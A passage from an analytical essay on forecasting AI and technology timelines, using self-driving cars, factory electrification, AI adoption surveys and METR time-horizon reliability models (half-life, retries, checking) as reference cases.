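He does have another reason for keeping the forecast open. Unlike an ordinary taxi, Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him off right at his house. This objection holds whether or not remote help counts, so a fair judge might call the forecast undecided.

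The meaning of "self-driving" has also changed. Brooks recalls that people originally imagined a family car that anyone could buy and send wherever they liked, and they now mean a taxi service. If the term means a car that can go anywhere, the history has no end point yet, because nobody claims to have reached level 5. A forecaster who uses self-driving cars as a source case can then estimate only the minimum time the target might take.

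### Driving as a lower bound

In 2019 Brooks used cars to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human abilities, was a long way off. People can drive, so a machine with all human abilities could drive too. It follows that AGI cannot come before machines that drive as well as people:

*T*(AGI) ≥ *T*(driving)

where *T* is the year of arrival. Brooks took Urmson's 30 to 50 years as the time needed for driving, which puts AGI no earlier than 2049 to 2069. Unlike an ordinary analogy, this argument doesn't need the two technologies to share a bottleneck. It needs only one ability to include the other.

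The inequality also constrains probabilities. Someone who gives a 20% chance to cars that can drive anywhere by 2035 can't consistently give a 40% chance to AGI by then. They could remove the inconsistency by lowering the 40%, as Brooks would, or by raising the 20%, on the grounds that AGI would solve driving when it arrived. Which change is right depends on whether the evidence about driving is stronger than the evidence about AGI.

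Brooks's evidence about driving was Urmson's estimate, which doesn't fit the argument well. The inequality is about the year in which a machine can first drive as well as a person, but in the fuller quotations Urmson was describing how long driverless cars would take to spread, including the time to build them and replace the cars people already own. When a reader raised the fuller quotations, Brooks answered that the early services would run in simplified, limited areas and that Urmson's 30 to 50 years referred to level 5. That is a possible reading, but Urmson's words are ambiguous.

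Brooks also concluded more than the inequality supports. He called the experts in a book of interviews by Martin Ford wildly optimistic, although their average date for AGI was 2099, at least 30 years after the bound he calculated. That conclusion requires the further claim that AGI will come long after self-driving cars. The inequality alone does conflict with the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast of 2029, and with the 37% of respondents at a 2018 conference who expected human-level AI within five to ten years.

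Christiano's view of driving undermines the further claim. Citing Moravec's paradox, he argues that driving may be at least as hard for a machine as engineering or science. If so, AGI could follow soon after machines that drive well. A system that does only an engineer's work could come even before good self-driving, because it doesn't need to drive. He adds that software engineers can test their code and think again, while a driver has to make a long series of snap judgements.

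Later developments have fit Christiano's view better. Coding assistants became useful, as Brooks acknowledges, even though they can't drive. This shows that other valuable abilities can advance despite slow progress on cars, but it doesn't refute the inequality, since a coding assistant isn't an AGI.

Self-driving cars changed Christiano's forecasts only a little. In 2023 he gave about a 30% chance that, by July 2033, AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. By then he thought that in 2016 he should have given a similar probability to the ten-city forecast for self-driving cars. But people who worked on cars had thought 30% was too high for that forecast, while the AGI researchers he most respected thought 30% was too low for AI.

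Another objection is that companies changed the task. Waymo's cars carry lidar, which measures distances with lasers, so they don't have to judge distance by sight as people do. Tesla relied on cameras, for years with a resolution of only 1.2 megapixels, so its software had a harder task than a driver with good eyesight. Tesla's delays may therefore have more to do with its cameras than with AI. Lidar doesn't invalidate Brooks's inequality, because an AGI could use it too, but it makes Waymo's success weaker evidence that machines can match human vision.

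Many driving systems combined separate programs and hand-written rules, partly so that engineers could check them. Language models learned almost everything within one large network, so a forecaster who compares the two is partly comparing two ways of building AI.

The car's computer is a bigger problem for the inequality. It has to be cheap, fit in the vehicle and run on the battery. A computer that draws 36 watts for ten hours uses 0.36 kilowatt-hours, less than 1% of a 55 kilowatt-hour battery. A hundred times as much computing on similar chips would use about 65% of the battery. Developers of language models could make their networks thousands of times larger by adding machines in a data centre, but car makers could not.

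Brooks's inequality concerns what a machine can do, whereas the dates people quote for self-driving cars refer to products on the road. An AGI that filled a data centre might pass any driving test over a fast connection but still be too large or expensive to run a taxi, or respond too slowly.

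## From first demonstration to wide use

People who say that self-driving cars took decades rarely name the two events they are counting between. They could start from Dickmanns's autobahn drive in 1987, the first finish of the desert race in 2005, or Brooks's ride on Highway 101 in one of Google's cars in 2012. They could stop at Waymo's first driverless public service in 2020 or at its tenth metropolitan area in 2026.

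| Counting from | To the first driverless public service, 2020 | To service in ten metropolitan areas, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway demonstration, 1987 | 33 years | 39 years |
| First finishers in the desert race, 2005 | 15 years | 21 years |
| Brooks's ride, 2012 | 8 years | 14 years |

The intervals range from 8 to 39 years, and two people who agree on every fact about cars can still choose opposite ends of that range. If a laboratory robot folds its first shirt in 2026, these intervals imply that a public laundry service would start between 2034 and 2059 and reach ten cities between 2040 and 2065.

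### Matching the demonstration

A newly demonstrated capability usually resembles the self-driving car of 1987. A freeway is an easy road for a machine, just as folding one shirt on a clear table is the easiest version of a laundry robot's job. By 2012, Google's car could take a visitor on a public freeway. The robot would reach a similar stage when visitors could bring their own laundry and a technician only had to step in now and then. In terms of what the machine can do, a first demonstration best matches the intervals that start in 1987, which give the latest predicted dates.

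Driverless cars and robots are a poor match in funding. Google started its driverless car project in 2009, 22 years after Dickmanns's drive, whereas a company with a promising robot in 2026 may find investors within months. The robot would then be comparable to driverless cars in 1987 in ability, but in 2009 or later in funding. Hetman met this difficulty when he tried to measure how far one technology trails another. The forecaster has to find out what happened in the years between and how much of it the new technology must repeat.

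Brooks recalls in *Deployment at scale takes decades* that in 1985 he and two researchers in Toulouse independently worked out how a robot could correct its own map. A robot's estimate of its position drifts as it moves. When it recognises a place it has visited before, it can measure the drift and correct its earlier position estimates too. Other researchers published better mathematics for the method in 1986, and hundreds of people spent the next 20 years trying to make it work well.

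Brooks's version, which used cameras, still wasn't really practical early this century. It became practical on a large scale once manufacturers were making cheap graphics chips for deep learning. He puts the wait at about 30 years. But anyone starting on a new robot skill in 2026 can buy those chips immediately, so a forecaster who reuses the 30-year figure is including a delay that may not happen again.

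The end point should depend on the question. Someone who wants to know when a machine will work without a person in it needs the date of the first driverless service, while someone planning a business in ten cities needs the later date. Dickmanns's drive was 39 years ago. The first public service opened 33 years after it, and Waymo then expanded from one metropolitan area to ten in a little over five years. Self-driving cars are therefore better evidence that engineering can take decades than that a working product spreads slowly. They may still turn out to be evidence of both, because ten areas is far from wide use.

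### Brooks's four time scales

Brooks argued in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026) that people make bad predictions because they jump between four processes that run at different speeds.

| Process | Brooks's interval | Some of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a research idea into a solid laboratory demonstration | 10–20 years, sometimes much longer | Neural networks |
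| Hype | No general figure | "AI agents", which went from no advertisements on San Francisco buses to a great many in about a year |
| Going from a well-engineered product to mass adoption | Typically 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Unix and Linux, self-driving cars |
| Reshaping the world economy | Over 50 years of deployment at scale | Home electricity, air transport, shipping containers |

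He adds that a gold rush often follows a solid laboratory result, with major variations on the same idea appearing every six months or so. Someone who first hears of a technology during the gold rush may assume that this pace is normal and expect customers to adopt the technology equally fast.

Neural networks are Brooks's main example of slow research. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the first computational model of a neuron in 1943, and by 1960 researchers had settled on a type recognisable in today's networks. In 2012 a deep network displaced older methods of labelling images, and large language models followed about a decade later. Brooks calls this sixty years of research, which is about right counting from 1960 but about twenty years too short counting from 1943. Either span is at least three times the upper end of his usual range. He allows for exceptions to that range,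 but this exception is the only research history he tells in any detail.

Brooks's software example also depends on the choice of milestones. Bell Labs began developing the Unix operating system in 1969, and companies were selling versions of it 15 years later. Work on Linux, a free version, began in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it in 2012, 43 years after the start of Unix and 21 after the start of Linux. Microsoft is an odd choice of end point, because it sold Windows, the dominant rival, and so had good reason to resist Linux. Brooks says that every graduate student in computer science had heard of Linux within five years. Ending instead at the year when half of web servers ran Linux might well give a shorter interval.

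The dates in these histories are checkable evidence, but the intervals are Brooks's generalisations from long experience. He asserts the 50-year figure without giving starting or finishing years for home electricity, air transport or shipping containers, and without looking for technologies that spread faster than his rule allows. His warning about jumping between processes is sound whatever the figures are, because a laboratory result alone can't show how long customers will take to buy a product that doesn't exist yet.

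### How factories took up electricity

Factory electrification is much better dated than most of Brooks's examples. The economic historian Paul David made it famous as a guide to computers, which in the late 1980s seemed to be doing little for measured productivity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he pointed out that electricity had once been equally disappointing. In 1899, well over a decade after Edison began selling power, electric motors provided less than 5% of the capacity driving American factory machines, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Both shares took about two more decades to reach half. David compared an observer of computers in 1990 with an observer of electricity in 1900.

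The design of steam-powered factories helps explain the delay. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes a single engine turning long shafts under the ceiling, with belts running down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. Machines had to stand in rows along the shafts, regardless of the order the work required, and a breakdown could stop a whole room.

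Factories probably began using electric motors in 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts, so one large motor might drive more than a thousand looms. In the 1890s some switched to group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a shorter shaft. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but fuel was at most about 3% of a product's cost, so the saving was less than 1% of the total.

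The large gains came from unit drive, which put a motor on every machine. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, and overhead cranes could carry materials anywhere in the building because there were no shafts in the way. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that factory output often rose by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers.

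Many owners still waited another 20 years. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, attribute this mainly to old factories that still worked and weren't worth replacing. Power from the regional utilities was also expensive until about 1914–17, when its price fell sharply in real terms. In the 1920s companies invested heavily in new plants, which they could design around unit drive. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by more than 5% a year over that decade, after growing by less than 1% a year for about three decades.

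Higher wages also contributed to the surge. Mass immigration from Europe had stopped, and after 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers was 50–70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. David and Wright think that expensive labour and electric power reinforced each other. Even a forecaster in 1900 who understood motors perfectly could not have foreseen the war and the immigration laws that helped determine when the surge came.

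The intervals vary as much for electricity as they do for cars. Electricity took 36 years from the first factory motor to reach half of factory power, and 46 to approach 80%. The intervals are 18 and 28 years if counted from Crocker's report of 1901, when engineers could see what unit drive was worth, and at most five and 15 years if counted from the fall in power prices. Even the longest interval, 46 years, is shorter than the 50 years of large-scale deployment that Brooks says such changes require, although his own example was electricity in homes.

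*Gains from factory electrification: Evidence from North Carolina 1905–1926* (2025) supports part of David's account and complicates the rest. It found that manufacturers who electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those who didn't, and it links the delays to power transmission and financial markets. An owner who couldn't get a power line or a loan had to wait, even if he understood the advantages. Some of the delay therefore came from an unfinished electricity system rather than from slow-moving factory owners.

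### Distance to capability and distance to use

Forecasters can keep these delays apart by dating two events. If *T*(capability) is the year in which a machine can do a job and *T*(use) is the year in which it is doing a stated share of that job in the economy, then

*T*(use) = *T*(capability) + *g*

where *g* is the time the technology takes to spread. A source case can be a good guide to one term and useless for the other. The history of robot hands may help to date a machine that can nurse a patient, for instance, but hospitals' past purchases of equipment are a better guide to how soon they would buy it.

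In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely on this separation to argue for treating AI like earlier general-purpose technologies. They expect its largest effects to take decades, however fast the models improve. Narayanan's slides on the essay divide the process into methods, such as language models; products, such as an AI code editor; early adoption by individuals; and adaptation, in which people change how they work to suit the technology. Each stage has its own speed limit. Their historical analogy is factory electrification, where an owner adopted electricity by replacing a steam engine with a motor and adapted to it by rebuilding the factory around unit drive.

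Their forecast is based on an analogy in which the stated bottleneck is the reorganisation of work, so critics can dispute that claim directly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel does so in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he calls talk of slow diffusion "cope for missing capabilities" (Patel, 2025). He argues that every job requires judgement and skills learned at work, and that these change from day to day. If firms are holding back because AI can't yet exercise that judgement or learn those skills, they might adopt it quickly once it can.

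Electrification is consistent with both explanations. Owners had to redesign their factories, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires, but they also had to wait for cheap power, which is closer to Patel's missing capability. One way to separate the explanations would be to stop improving a model and watch its users. Firms should keep finding more uses for it for years if reorganisation is the bottleneck, whereas use should level off until a better model comes out if the bottleneck is ability. Nobody gets to observe this because developers release new models so often.

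*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects to the choice of reference class. It grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI the same sort of thing as electricity. The objection is logically fair, since two technologies can both start slowly for different reasons, but the essay doesn't give another interval to use instead.

In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. He defines the "diffusion gap" as the time from AGI's arrival until AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance that it is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten.

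Alexander bases his estimate of ten years on the spread of personal computers. He reckons that about 20 years passed between PCs becoming invaluable for most jobs and most jobs using them. He halves that figure because, he says, AI has so far spread faster than the PC in nearly every way. He doesn't say when PCs became invaluable, and moving that date by five years would change the 20-year figure by a quarter.

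He also says the gap could be much shorter because a sufficiently capable AI could help companies adopt it. It could train the staff and do the work that, with computers, required an IT department, security experts and specialist software. Electric motors could not help anyone redesign a factory. However, he considers regulation a very strong argument for a longer gap, although he thinks it has delayed even Waymo by only about five years.

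People start using weaker versions of a technology before it is fully capable, so the two terms don't simply add. Waymo carried paying passengers in Phoenix's suburbs long before it could serve ten metropolitan areas, and companies already use AI that falls well short of Alexander's definition. Some of the reorganisation may therefore be done by the time the capability arrives, which would shorten *g*.

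### Whether adoption is speeding up

A reader told Brooks that the car had taken 50 years to become commonplace, and suggested that generative AI might need only ten. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, and that people had made it in all of his examples. If so, that is a good reason to distrust a feeling that one's own time is special, but it isn't evidence about how long technologies take to become commonplace. To find out whether that time is shrinking, someone has to measure the interval between the same two milestones in successive technologies.

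There is some evidence that the lags between first demonstration and wide use have shrunk. David noted in 1990 that computers were spreading faster than electric motors had. If the years after 1990 had matched those after 1900 one for one, the computer's equivalent of the 1919 productivity surge would have come in 2009. American productivity growth instead picked up in the mid-1990s and had slowed again before 2009. David didn't forecast a date, but a forecast based on his comparison would have been more than a decade too late.

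Surveys of AI use offer evidence for both sides. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals in one survey were using generative AI for work in November 2025, three years after ChatGPT came out. About 18% of American firms were using AI at the end of that year. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of firms using AI at 19.8% in early May 2026, and at 37% among firms with at least 250 employees.

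Much of the difference comes from what each survey counts. A worker who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email counts as a user straight away, whether or not the employer has decided to adopt AI. A survey that counts firms gives a plumber with two assistants the same weight as a bank. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, weighted firms by number of employees, the share using AI rose from 18% to 32%.

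The firms' figures are also easy to misread as a trend. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about "any business function". Comparing figures from before and after the change would mix real growth with the effect of the broader question. Allen reports that the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025 under the old wording. Under the new wording, it stayed between 17% and 20% from December to May, and hardly changed among firms with fewer than 20 employees.

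Firms' plans have become a fairly good short-term guide to how many will use AI. A Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, described by TechInformed, found that in the third quarter of 2023 businesses expected the share using AI to grow by over 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. The Federal Reserve (2026) found a similar match in the first half of 2025.

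The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 21% in about half a year. At that rate, six percentage points a year, half of firms would be using AI in about five years, in 2031. An S-shaped curve through the same two figures reaches half around the end of 2029. Two survey readings are too few to give much confidence in either date, but both are within nine years of ChatGPT's release, whereas electricity took 36 years to reach half of factory power.

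That comparison overstates AI's progress, because a firm counts as a user if it used AI for anything in the past two weeks, whereas the electricity figure is a share of all the power driving factory machines. The equivalent for AI would be the share of all work that AI does. This is close to what Alexander is trying to forecast, but none of these surveys measures it.

Chatbots also had an advantage that not every new capability shares, because people already had the phones, computers and internet connections they needed to use ChatGPT when it came out. Supplying these might otherwise have been the slowest step in its adoption. Brooks accepts that software costs nothing to copy and can spread to thousands of machines if the machines already exist. A company selling household robots has to find parts, build every robot and repair the ones that break. Fast adoption of chatbots is therefore little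 reason to expect fast adoption of robots.

Reorganisation may not have become any quicker either. An employee can start using a chatbot in a minute without the firm changing how it works, much as a factory owner could replace a steam engine with a motor and leave the shafts in place. In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking firms a second set of extra questions on AI, which also cover changes to workflows, staff training and investment in new technology. Answers collected over several years would test Narayanan and Kapoor's analogy better than a count of users would.

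## How long it takes to become reliable

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022 and came away unimpressed by demonstrations. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, he recalled a perfect drive around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014, which made him think a product was very close. He explains the long wait that followed as a "march of nines", in which each added nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, cuts the failure rate tenfold and takes about as much work as the one before. By his rough recollection, Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there and still had more to go.

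A perfect ride is weak evidence because unreliable cars also give perfect rides. A car that completes 90% of its trips will impress nine visitors in ten, and a car that completes 99.99% will impress nearly all of them. The ride therefore raises the odds that the visitor is in the better car by a factor of only

0.9999 / 0.9 ≈ 1.11

Ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 299 trips in a row without a failure, and ruling out a 0.1% rate takes about 3,000.

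Karpathy gave no measurements to support his claim that each extra nine of reliability takes equal work, and the same arithmetic gives some reason to doubt it. Engineers have to find failures before they can fix them, and after each nine they must drive ten times as far to find the same number of failures. The claim is more plausible for a company whose customers do the driving than for a laboratory with three robots.

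Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had used the same comparison in a 2023 interview with Patel. He declined to say how long AGI would take, but said he grounded himself by thinking about self-driving cars. He said a Tesla "looks like it does everything" but clearly had a long way to go in reliability, and he thought OpenAI's models might be in a similar position. Patel then asked what the explanation would be if language models had produced little economic value by 2030. Sutskever thought this unlikely, but said the best explanation would be that the models were unreliable and people still had to double-check every answer.

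Sutskever's comparison gives no rate of progress, so nobody can get a date from it. Karpathy's gives a rate of one nine every 20 to 30 months. Patel mentioned that a human driver makes a mistake about once in 400,000 miles, or once in 40,000 ten-mile trips, which is 4.6 nines. A car that completes 90% of such trips needs another 3.6 nines to match that, which would take six to nine years at Tesla's pace. Another technology might need fewer nines or gain them faster, even if Karpathy is right that each nine takes the same amount of work.

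### Converting nines into years

For work done on a computer, the best-known measurements come from METR, a research non-profit. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the time where it has no good measurement. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an AI usually finishes several times faster than a person, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean it works alone for two hours.

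Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule that connects the horizons at different success rates. He assumed that an AI has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time. This would be true if a long task were a chain of steps and failing at any step ruined the whole task. Success then declines with length as a radioactive element decays with time, and the 50% horizon *h* is the half-life. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is

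*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

An AI with a horizon of one working day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work but only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The length of task it can complete at success rate *r* is

*t*(*r*) = *h* × ln(1/*r*) / ln 2

At 99%, ln(1/*r*) is about 0.01005, and ln 2 is about 0.693, so the 50% horizon is about 69 times as long as the 99% horizon. The 50% horizon therefore has to double about 6.1 times (2^6.1 ≈ 69) before the AI can succeed 99% of the time on tasks where it now succeeds 50% of the time.

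| Success rate | Times shorter than the 50% horizon | Doublings needed | Wait at one doubling every four months | Wait at 0.6 doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1 | 1.6 | 7 months | 2.7 years |
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.7 | 11 months | 4.5 years |
| 99% | 69 | 6.1 | 2.0 years | 10 years |
| 99.9% | 693 | 9.4 | 3.1 years | 16 years |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 12.8 | 4.3 years | 21 years |

Each nine after the second takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings. That is 13 months at the faster rate, which is close to METR's recent figure for software, and five and a half years at the slower rate, which is METR's estimate for Tesla's cars. Two forecasters who accept everything Karpathy says about nines can therefore still disagree by eight years about when an AI that now succeeds half the time will succeed 99% of the time.

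The table assumes that horizons at every success rate double at the same pace. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's method, supports this for two success rates, with doubling times of 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon. But one of its main authors, writing for METR (2026), cautioned that the two aren't fully independent estimates. METR fits a curve with only two adjustable numbers to each AI's results and reads both horizons off it, so a change in one part of the results can change both horizons.

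### How well the half-life model fits

Ord's model implies that an AI's 80% horizon is 3.1 times shorter than its 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that it was four to six times shorter. Ord's example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. He reasonably thought this fourfold gap was close enough to his model's prediction, given how noisy the data were.

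The fit was much worse for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. On METR's older set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR put its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, nearly 11 times shorter. The 80% horizon would have to double 3.4 times to reach the 50% horizon. At four months per doubling, that would take 14 months, twice as long as in the table.

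In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a curve that has one more adjustable number, *k*:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

This is the half-life model if *k* is 1, but if *k* is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates for AI models clustered around 0.6. With that value, the 80% horizon is 6.6 times shorter than the 50% horizon, which is closer to what METR found. The 99% horizon is about 1,160 times shorter, or 10.2 doublings behind. At four months per doubling, 99% reliability comes 3.4 years after 50%, compared with two years under the half-life model. Each further nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) takes 22 months instead of 13.

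Ord called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and in an example Ord gave, Hamilton's 99% horizon was one-twentieth as long as METR's.

A *k* below 1 also doesn't prove that an AI becomes steadier as it works, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, as Ord noted in a 2025 footnote. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and an AI has a half-life of 16 hours on the easy ones and one hour on the hard ones. Its failure rate is constant within every task, but over the whole set its 50% horizon is three hours and its 80% horizon is 40 minutes, 4.5 times shorter. Hard tasks cause most of the failures at short lengths, and nearly all the long tasks the AI completes are easy ones.

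In this example, the 99% horizon is 14 minutes for easy tasks, 52 seconds for hard ones and about 100 seconds for the mixture. The overall figure would mislead anyone with a particular job in mind, because it is too short for easy tasks and too long for hard ones.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's curves can't separate the two explanations, then looked at repeated runs of the same task. In the main analyses, no AI's results clearly showed a declining failure rate. For five leading AIs on the older tasks, the results suggested that the rate rises over at least part of the task. If so, reaching 99% on any one kind of job takes fewer doublings than in the table. But Zhao's conclusion depends on assumptions that can't be checked against the data. On METR's newer tasks, the conclusion disappears if one keeps only the tasks that METR actually timed people on.

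An experiment can avoid the problem of mixed difficulty by varying the length of one kind of task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 runs of this sort. In 28 of 36 combinations of AI and task, a constant chance of failure per step fitted the results better than a straight-line decline or a sudden drop. This is good support for Ord's original idea, though the comparison did not include a curve like Hamilton's. The kind of task affected how steeply success fell almost as much as the AI did.

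In the other eight combinations, strong models were nearly perfect up to a critical length and then failed. Successful demonstrations below that length, however many, would not have revealed the drop.

Part of the gap between the two horizons comes from the curve METR fits to the results. A March note from METR (2026) showed that a few failures on very easy tasks make the curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. Counting every result on tasks under 15 minutes as a success for Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, reduced its 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine and almost doubled its 80% horizon, to over two hours. The ratio between them fell by about 60%. The 11-fold gap for Opus 4.5 may therefore exaggerate how unreliable it was on tasks of moderate length.

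### Cars and software compared

The Tesla figure of 0.6 doublings a year comes from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025. METR took nine existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and estimated how long each task would take a person. It then worked out which time horizon best explained each AI's published scores. If a benchmark gave only an overall score, METR assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as on METR's own tasks.

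On science questions, maths contests and programming, the leading models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Their horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's cars grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR warned that benchmarks are usually easier than real work in the same field, and that people may build them mainly where they expect progress soon. The rates METR measured for software may therefore overstate progress on software work in general.

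The data on Tesla are weak. They come from a website that combines owner surveys with records from two tracking apps. METR counted each driver takeover as a failure and converted miles to hours by assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. It then multiplied the average time between takeovers by ln 2 to get a 50% horizon, which assumes Ord's constant failure rate. Owners may use the system mainly where they expect it to work, and a driver can take over out of impatience as well as fear. METR considered it a bigger problem to leave out Waymo, which was probably far ahead but did not publish the necessary figures.

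Karpathy's recollection implies much faster progress. Two or three nines in five years is 6.6 to 10 doublings, or 1.3 to 2 a year. At METR's rate, Tesla would have made three doublings in that time, which is less than one nine. Karpathy may have been thinking of parts of the system, such as recognising a stop sign, rather than whole trips. The early nines may also have been easier than the ones Tesla's customers were waiting for, in which case each nine does not take the same amount of work.

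The discrepancy affects what a forecaster can learn from self-driving cars. On Karpathy's figures, Tesla's failure rate halved every six to nine months, about as fast as METR's software horizons doubled between 2019 and 2025. If so, self-driving cars took a long time mainly because driving needs so many nines, and a technology whose job needs only two could become reliable quickly. On METR's figures, each nine also took a long time, and a forecaster would want to know whether the cause of that slowness also applies to the new technology.

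Patel suggested to Karpathy that one such cause was the time spent on basic perception and common sense, which developers now get from a general AI model at the start. Applying such a model to a new field might therefore be more like taking a working self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because language models still make many mistakes and nobody knows how much of this perception and common sense they supply. But he agreed that software is far easier to change and copy than anything physical.

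METR's figures since 2025 show faster progress on software tasks, but they are also harder to trust at the upper end. In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised its time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.5 to 5 hours 20 minutes. The doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The 6.1 doublings would take between 18 months and 3.3 years, depending on which rate continues.

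METR had measured how long humans took on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. A few tasks can also change a result substantially. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks, but 7 hours 11 minutes without those that METR has made public. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

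Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates the difficulty of each METR task from how well AIs did on it. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Under the half-life model, an AI with a 50% horizon of five hours has a 99% horizon of about four minutes. The first three doublings of that 99% horizon would fall mostly in the easier range and the next three mostly in the harder one, so the early doublings might be a poor guide to how quickly the later ones would come.

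Nobody has measured a 99% horizon directly. The January post estimated that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, more than METR has altogether. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks would have to be faulty. If 2% were impossible to complete, even a perfect AI could not score above 98%, and METR would estimate its 99% horizon as zero.

### Checking and retrying

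Karpathy accepts that failures in many jobs do less harm than failures in driving. But he thinks failures in serious software can be as harmful, since one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. Paul Christiano, who lost his bets on driverless taxis, objects that in most work, unlike in driving, people can check the result and try again.

Retrying can be very powerful. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a perfect check shows which attempts worked, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

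1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

When *p* is 50%, the chance that at least one of seven attempts works is 99.2%. The AI would need only about two attempts on average, because it stops as soon as one works. Under these conditions, a user could have 99% reliability now, using about twice as much computing, instead of waiting for 6.1 doublings.

But attempts at the same task are far from independent. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore raise its success rate on these tasks to about two-thirds at most. Across METR's sets of repeated runs, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were all successes or all failures, compared with the 60% or so they would have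 expected if the runs had been independent.

This consistency helps users in another way, because an AI that has done a job several times will probably do it again. Zhao cites a 2026 preprint by Merlet Echavarría on the task length at which an AI has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. If the failure rate is constant within each task, four successes in a row are exactly as likely as one success on a task four times as long, so this horizon should be four times shorter than the 50% horizon for a single success. Merlet Echavarría found that it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter.

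A company with a repetitive job could therefore test an AI on it and use the AI only for the kinds of work it handles well, without waiting for it to be reliable at everything. But the evidence comes from rerunning identical tasks, and real work varies, as invoices do from week to week.

Christiano's objection also needs a good way to check the work. Suppose that the check always passes correct work and catches a share *d* of the failures, and that the AI keeps trying until something passes. The share of accepted work that is correct is

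*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

If *p* is 50% and a check catches 90% of failures, 91% of the accepted work is correct. To reach 99%, the check has to catch 99% of failures, so the reliability the user needs now has to come from the check.

If a person checks the AI's work, checking has to be much quicker than doing the job. An AI that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, and so two checks. If each check takes more than half as long as the job, the person would save time by doing the job alone, which is close to the disappointment Sutskever described.

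Automatic checks take little effort, but they miss things. METR reports that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. According to the January post, some jobs need a success rate above 98% to be worth automating, because failures are costly and hard to detect. The post also says that an AI that needs half as much help won't necessarily save half the labour, since its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

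People also check AI systems outside office work. Waymo's remote workers can help if a car recognises a problem and has time to stop, so passengers don't depend entirely on the software's reliability. But when an AI writes a confident but wrong legal opinion, nobody has a reason to look at it again.

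## Choosing which earlier technologies to compare

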